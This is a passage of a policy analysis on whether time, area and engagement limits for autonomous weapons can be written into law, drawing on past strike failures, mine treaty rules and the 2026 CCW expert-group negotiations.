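Short limits are not enough. At Grdelica and Kabul, people came into danger within seconds or minutes, and the mistakes about Ahmadi, the Tornado and the school all existed before anyone fired. Short limits are still useful, but they can prevent only the harm caused by a weapon staying active while its surroundings change. Mines are the only weapons in these cases that stayed active for long, so the other cases provide little evidence about whether a six-hour search would have gone worse than a half-hour one.

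There is less evidence about whether long limits always fail. The bridge at Grdelica shows that part of an assessment can stay valid for a long time, and the model suggests that a whole assessment can too where changes are rare. Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can keep control over weapons that select and strike targets without live supervision by setting constraints and targeting parameters in advance. That is plausible for a closed area of sea with well-tracked traffic. But limiting where the weapon may go does not keep civilians out of that area, so Wood's argument still depends on the commander being able to predict the environment.

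In all the attacks except those with mines, people had picked out a particular bridge, car, aircraft or building, sometimes with a computer's help. The lessons about the environment still largely apply to autonomous weapons, because trains arrive and children run into courtyards regardless of who or what is aiming. If anything, the problem is harder when the weapon selects the target. The planners at Grdelica could have asked when trains would cross that bridge, but a commander who sends a weapon to find tanks anywhere in 25 km² does not know which tank it will strike, so cannot ask who is likely to be near it.

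The lessons from these cases about misidentifying targets apply less well to autonomous weapons. The people watching Ahmadi's car formed a false story about him, which a simple sensor could not do. A weapon that responded only to the radar emissions of an air-defence battery would not have attacked the car or the school. It would also have used current sensor data, while a missile sent to stored coordinates hits whatever is there. An autonomous weapon may therefore rely less on old information than the weapons that hit the school in Minab. However, current data did not help Ahmadi or the crew of the Tornado. A sensor can misidentify an object even with current data, and a weapon that detects only its target will not detect the people nearby.

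The choice of cases is also biased, because inquiries investigate attacks that go wrong and nobody lists the attacks in which the assessment stayed accurate until the weapon hit. Five kinds of disaster therefore cannot show how often assessments go out of date or provide a value for λ. Armed forces could estimate λ from the huge amount of drone video they already hold. For a given type of place, analysts could pick moments at random, record what a commander would have concluded from the video then, and measure the time until something happened that would have changed the decision. The results would apply only to places similar to those in the video, and an enemy could still behave differently once a weapon was overhead. But the results would give a commander a better basis for choosing between thirty minutes and six hours than an impression that the area looks quiet.

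## Whether limits on time and area can be written into a rule

Data on how quickly an area changes could help a commander choose between a time limit of thirty minutes and one of six hours, but would not oblige anyone to choose the shorter one. Governments could set a maximum in a treaty, write a general standard for commanders to interpret for each mission, or leave the choice to commanders under existing law. Diplomats in Geneva spent three years drafting a general standard, and the version they adopted in September 2026 leaves more to commanders than earlier drafts did.

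### Numbers that governments have already accepted

The CCW, the convention under which these diplomats meet, already contains time limits in days. Its Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, covers mines that armies scatter from aircraft or fire in shells, often without knowing exactly where each one lands. No more than 10% of anti-personnel mines delivered this way may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up feature that disables it, such as a battery that runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

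The rule allows an army that scatters 10,000 of these mines to leave up to 1,000 that have not destroyed themselves after a month, and up to ten that still work after four months. If 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in no more than 1% of cases if the mines are to meet the four-month limit.

Under the same protocol, soldiers may set up certain mines that fire fragments in one direction, without the usual fence and markings, for at most 72 hours. They must stay close by and watch the area to keep civilians out.

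Two other treaties are even more relevant here. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a free-floating contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts some sensor-guided ones, but only if each contains fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition weighs more than 4 kg and is designed to detect and strike a single target. In effect, this caps how many targets one such munition may strike.

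### Why the numbers worked for mines

An army usually needs scattered mines for days or weeks, but the mines can injure civilians for decades. Almost any limit between those two periods would prevent most of the later harm while barely reducing the mines' military usefulness, so nobody had to prove that 30 days was better than 25 or 40.

Mines also suit a fixed time limit because they work the same way wherever they land. Manufacturers can build in and test the timer, and inspectors can take a mine apart to check it. The United States already had scatterable mines that destroyed themselves within hours or days, so it gave up little by agreeing. States that could not comply at once had up to nine years to do so.

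Even with these advantages, states agreed on periods and failure rates only for anti-personnel mines. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". The mine should stop working when it no longer serves its military purpose, and the army that uses it decides how long that is.

Most of these reasons do not apply to a weapon that searches for tanks, because it is dangerous during the same hours that it is useful. Suppose a treaty capped every search at one hour and 5 km². With the invented rates of change used earlier, the chance that nothing important changes during such a search is about 99.8% on the open sea, 90% on farmland and near zero in a town, so the cap would be needlessly strict at sea and would protect almost nobody in the town.

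A cap would also be hard to check, because the duration of a search may be a software setting that a crew can change in seconds. Commanders might treat the maximum as permission, without asking whether an hour was too long where they were fighting. Campaigners similarly worried that rules for self-destructing mines would make those mines look acceptable. Most states later banned all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct.

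Supporters of numerical limits still have a good argument, which is that a soldier can follow "one hour" under pressure and a government cannot easily stretch it, whereas governments can argue for years about what "adequate" means. States could reduce the problem of different surroundings by setting different limits for different kinds of place. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already does something similar by banning their use from aircraft against military objectives within a "concentration of civilians". A rule like this could ban autonomous weapons from towns and leave more freedom at sea, although states would then argue about which villages counted as towns.

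The mine protocol's limit on cut-off failures carries over quite well, because engineers can test a cut-off mechanism without knowing who will enter the area. A treaty could let the commander choose how long the weapons search and still require that no more than one in 1,000 keeps searching after that period ends.

### A standard without numbers

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the expert group in Geneva concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The diplomats have not tried to agree on a maximum number of minutes or square kilometres. In 2024 the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced more detailed wording, which diplomats called the rolling text because he revised it repeatedly.

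Article 36 (2025) complained that an early version lacked a clear requirement for users to understand a weapon and its potential effects in the place where they use it. The version before the GGE on LAWS in December 2025 partly met this complaint. It would have banned the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Under it, states should also ensure that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example through the limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements mentioned earlier. A separate clause would have confined these weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

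The December text called the human role "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Pakistan had explained "judgement" and "control" a few months earlier, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to carry out those decisions, for example by setting an attack's area and duration, or by stopping or changing it. "Context-appropriate" means the amount of control needed depends on the situation.

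A general standard of this kind can apply differently at sea and in a town without setting a number for each. In the September 2026 debate on the draft, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC defended the lack of precise limits on area or time, saying that all the measures were required but their details would vary. Norway wanted to keep the limit on the number of engagements, because making a weapon stop for a new authorisation after a set number of strikes is a practical way to keep its results in line with the commander's intent.

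The obvious weakness is the word "adequately". In the six-hour version of the example, a careful commander on farmland would conclude that nobody can adequately anticipate who will be near the tanks at 15:50, but a careless one could look at an empty map and conclude the opposite. A reviewer would find little in the wording to judge that conclusion by. But a general standard at least requires the commander to answer the question and gives weapon designers a reason to build in timers and boundaries.

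### Leaving the limits to the commander

Several governments wanted the measures on duration and area to be optional. Israel told the session they were practical tools for particular circumstances, and asked for the words "where appropriate" in the sentence introducing them. Canada said the measures should depend on the context and were not cumulative obligations. This reasoning is much the same as the earlier argument that existing law is enough.

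Discretion also suits weapons that must react very quickly. Singapore gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive in seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully. It was objecting to an Irish proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation.

Norway supported a version of the Irish proposal and denied that it required constant human control. It said that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply the judgement to the weapon at that point. In the six-hour version, this would mean that if the commander has to reconsider at noon because refugees are approaching, there must be some way to stop the weapon then. Norway based this on the duty of constant care, which it said requires reassessment as circumstances change. It was therefore unhappy with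 the Chair's wording, which seemed to suggest that a decision before activation was always enough.

Pakistan also saw a danger that a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith, before launch, that a weapon would comply with the law, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander who launches a weapon at 10:00 after a thorough check has taken care, but cannot restrain the weapon at noon without a link to it.

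Israel, by contrast, objected that the Chair's wording could require a human determination for each specific use of a weapon, which it said humanitarian law does not require. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through the design of the weapon, its settings and the planning of the mission. This is very close to the view that a commander can set the conditions for a strike in advance, whereas Norway's wording would allow for a later decision.

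The dispute also extended to word order. Israel said that people could read "human judgement and control" as meaning ongoing human control, and preferred "control and human judgement". Pakistan replied that if only the judgement is called human, readers may think a machine can supply the control. Norway disliked the change too, but could accept it if the rest of the text made the human role clear.

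### What survived the final week

On Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch presented a revised draft. According to the session's United Nations transcript, Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" but warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package. The United States praised the overall balance but wanted to ensure the text stated the law accurately. The Chair stopped the clock on 4 September, and the group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus in the early hours of 5 September.

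Compared with the December draft, the main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on their use | No such ban |
| Types of targets, duration and geographical scope | States should ensure limits on them | Probably still included |
| Number of engagements | States should ensure a limit on it | No limit mentioned |
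| Defined perimeter and military objects only | States should restrict weapons to both | Apparently dropped by July |
| Changes that the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without a human | Unclear |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| The weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects | States should ensure that people understand them | Probably only that people can understand them |
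| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | No mention |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | No such clause |

Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with a June draft and listed the cap on engagements and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects among the deletions. It did not list the limits on duration and geographical scope. Both limits were still in the draft that states debated earlier in the week, and that Thursday the Chair described the relevant paragraph as essentially in line with the 2023 report. They therefore probably survived, since removing them would have meant retreating from what the group had agreed three years earlier.

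The evidence conflicts on whether the clause about a weapon changing its own mission was deleted. Hankyoreh 21 also lists that clause as deleted, but Turkey was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the adoption. The clause may have been removed that evening or kept in a weaker form. The perimeter clause seems to have been removed earlier, since the December draft had five measures for human control, with the perimeter in the last, and the July draft discussed by the ICRC had four.

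The loss of the cap on engagements matters because a short time and a small area do not limit how many strikes a weapon makes. A specific cap is also easier for a designer to build and for a reviewer to check than a general limit on "scale", although those who wanted to delete the cap could say that "scale" already covers it, and Norway accepted this.

### The ban that disappeared

The deleted ban came closest to making predictability a binding requirement. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel wanted to keep the requirement that users can limit a weapon's effects but drop the requirement that they can anticipate them. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information they have, and that surprises are common in war. The United States called the ban redundant because another clause already allowed these weapons to be used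 only lawfully. Austria found the objections hard to understand, since the ban had long been in the text without complaint and fully reflected existing duties.

Israel has a point about the wording of existing law. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires, and that provision does not mention anticipating those effects. But it is hard to see how a commander could limit effects that nobody can foresee, except by confining the weapon to so small an area and so short a time that almost nothing can happen. The proportionality rule also depends on expected harm, so a commander cannot apply it without some idea of what harm to expect.

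If the ban only repeated existing law, as both the United States and Austria suggested, deleting it changed no state's obligations. But the deletion could allow a government defending a long search to argue that states considered a rule on foreseeable effects and chose not to adopt it. Others could answer that states removed the rule because it duplicated existing law.

The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the December draft, but by June the text said that states must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the operation of these weapons to a sufficient degree. Russia, India and Israel objected that some of the terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, under which predictability means reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey said that absolute predictability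 was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

None of these terms remains in the final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) relays a press report that diplomats from those two countries made the cuts in the last 15 hours of the talks. According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), that story first appeared in the Washington Post and was based on documents and three people familiar with the negotiations.

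The report keeps a weaker idea. In den Bosch later told diplomats, in a meeting covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the report requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. On the Thursday, he had explained that the wording was changed from "are understood" because understanding is difficult to ensure. That is true, but an army could meet the new wording if its engineers were able to understand the weapon and the commander who launched it did not. Article 36 had asked for the user to understand it.

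### A "specific group of targets"

Limits on duration and area apply only to weapons the report covers. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari examines paragraph 25, which describes them as combinations of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without a human operating them. He calls the description a mixed success. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the combination can change from one strike to the next. This also complicates a limit on area, because the sensors may cover far more ground than the weapon that fires.

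The paragraph deals separately with targets that people choose. As in the December draft, a weapon remains covered if a human has only described what it should look for. But the text treats a "specific group of targets" differently, and delegations asked what this meant. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch explained before the adoption that the phrase means a grouping determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified, and not a class of objects from which the machine chooses.

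The instruction in the example, to strike any armoured vehicle in the field, describes such a class. If the commander had instead ordered the weapon at 10:00 to strike four particular tanks beside a barn, those tanks would be a specific group, and the attack could fall outside the description. The distinction makes sense at 10:01, when the four tanks are still beside the barn and the commander has chosen them much as a gunner chooses a target.

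By 15:50 the four tanks may have moved, and three others of the same model may have joined them. If the weapon recognises the model but not the individual tank, and strikes one of the seven at random, the chance that it hits one of the original four is 57%. The commander chose a specific group of tanks, but the weapon can select any tank of that model. The swarm described in Just Security, sent after tanks that had scattered within 20 minutes, had the same problem.

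In den Bosch did not say when such a designation expires, which could create a serious gap. If an old designation still kept a weapon outside the description, the weapon would also be exempt from the limits on duration and area, including the time limit that would stop the designation from getting old.

The most sensible reading is that a group remains specific only while the weapon can tell its members from other objects of the same kind. That could be days for a single warship with a distinctive sound, but it may be minutes for tanks on a busy road. The Chair's other remarks support this reading. He said that the rules on classes and groups must be read consistently, and that the description depends on what a system can do rather than what it was designed for. A weapon that can search for any tank would therefore be hard to exclude just because its crew described the targets as one formation.

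However, his statement is not part of the report, and governments that want a wider exception may give it little weight. Turkey was the only delegation to speak after him, and it began by saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25. A weapon outside the description is still subject to the ordinary law on attacks, so a commander who doubts whether the seven tanks include the original four must still do everything feasible to verify the targets. That doubt matters less if all seven are plainly enemy tanks with no civilians nearby, because the strike may then be lawful whichever tank the weapon hits.

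### How far governments are willing to go

Turkey joined the consensus but attached conditions that limit the report's effect. It said that the word "must" in the text only restated states' existing duties, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. In its view, control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and the clause on mission parameters does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters that a human has approved. Turkey also opposed treating the work as a step towards a binding instrument. On this interpretation, the wording on duration and area would describe good practice.

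Russia told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It supports human control but wants each state to decide the forms and methods. If states also set their own limits on time and area, one army could normally allow a search to last half an hour and another six hours, and both could say that humans were in control. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by war. That may be true of some weapons, but it is no reason to let each state decide how long its weapons may search.

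The United States was less opposed to a common text than Russia. It said the draft was robust enough to move the discussion forward, and its main stated concern was legal accuracy. It also suggested judging users by what they considered in good faith from the information reasonably available at the time. This would add the rule against hindsight to the text and leave users a good deal of discretion over how long a search may last.

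Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations because important paragraphs had been deleted and a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the report a solid basis for a treaty, and warned that more years of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open questions. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion. It regretted the cuts but counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55%. The forum works by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

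Support grew before the Review Conference. On 23 October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiations on a draft protocol, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had wanted to finish a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on these weapons. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

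Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. By the time it ended on the 21st, countries had agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument by consensus, but did not decide what legal force it would have. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) says this opens a path towards an agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it an "empty agreement", as Løvold reports. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology.

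Tegmark's description is a little too harsh, because the states did agree to produce something and have a consensus text to start from. But the states that removed the cap on engagements in September can block any attempt to restore it. These talks are therefore very unlikely to produce a treaty with fixed limits in minutes and square kilometres by 2028.

### A duty to set a number

Governments could still write a fairly precise rule without setting the limits on time and area themselves. Before each activation, the commander would have to set a maximum duration, area and number of strikes, and record when someone last checked the area. The weapon would have to stop at whichever limit it reached first. The rule would also set a maximum failure rate for the cut-off mechanism, as the mine protocol does for self-destruction. To continue, the commander would have to check the area again and make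 a new decision.

For the half-hour version of the example, the record might list an area of 1 km², an end time of 10:30, four strikes and a last check at 09:55. For the six-hour version, it would list 25 km² and an end time of 16:00, and the commander would have to explain why a check at 09:55 was good enough for a strike at 15:50. There may be a good explanation on a closed range with guards on the roads, but on farmland with open roads, an investigator could see from the record that the commander had none.

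This approach is modest enough that some reluctant states might accept it. American policy already requires autonomous weapons to stop or seek new input if they cannot keep to the time and area the commander intended. Russia could still choose its own methods. But Israel objected in September even to making a list of general measures mandatory, and armed forces may not want records that an investigator could later use against them.

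A commander could also comply with a duty to set numerical limits by writing down a month and a whole province, and the rule would then ensure only that the weapon stopped on time. The duty therefore needs a general standard alongside it, such as the deleted requirement that users can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, which would make such broad limits very hard to justify.
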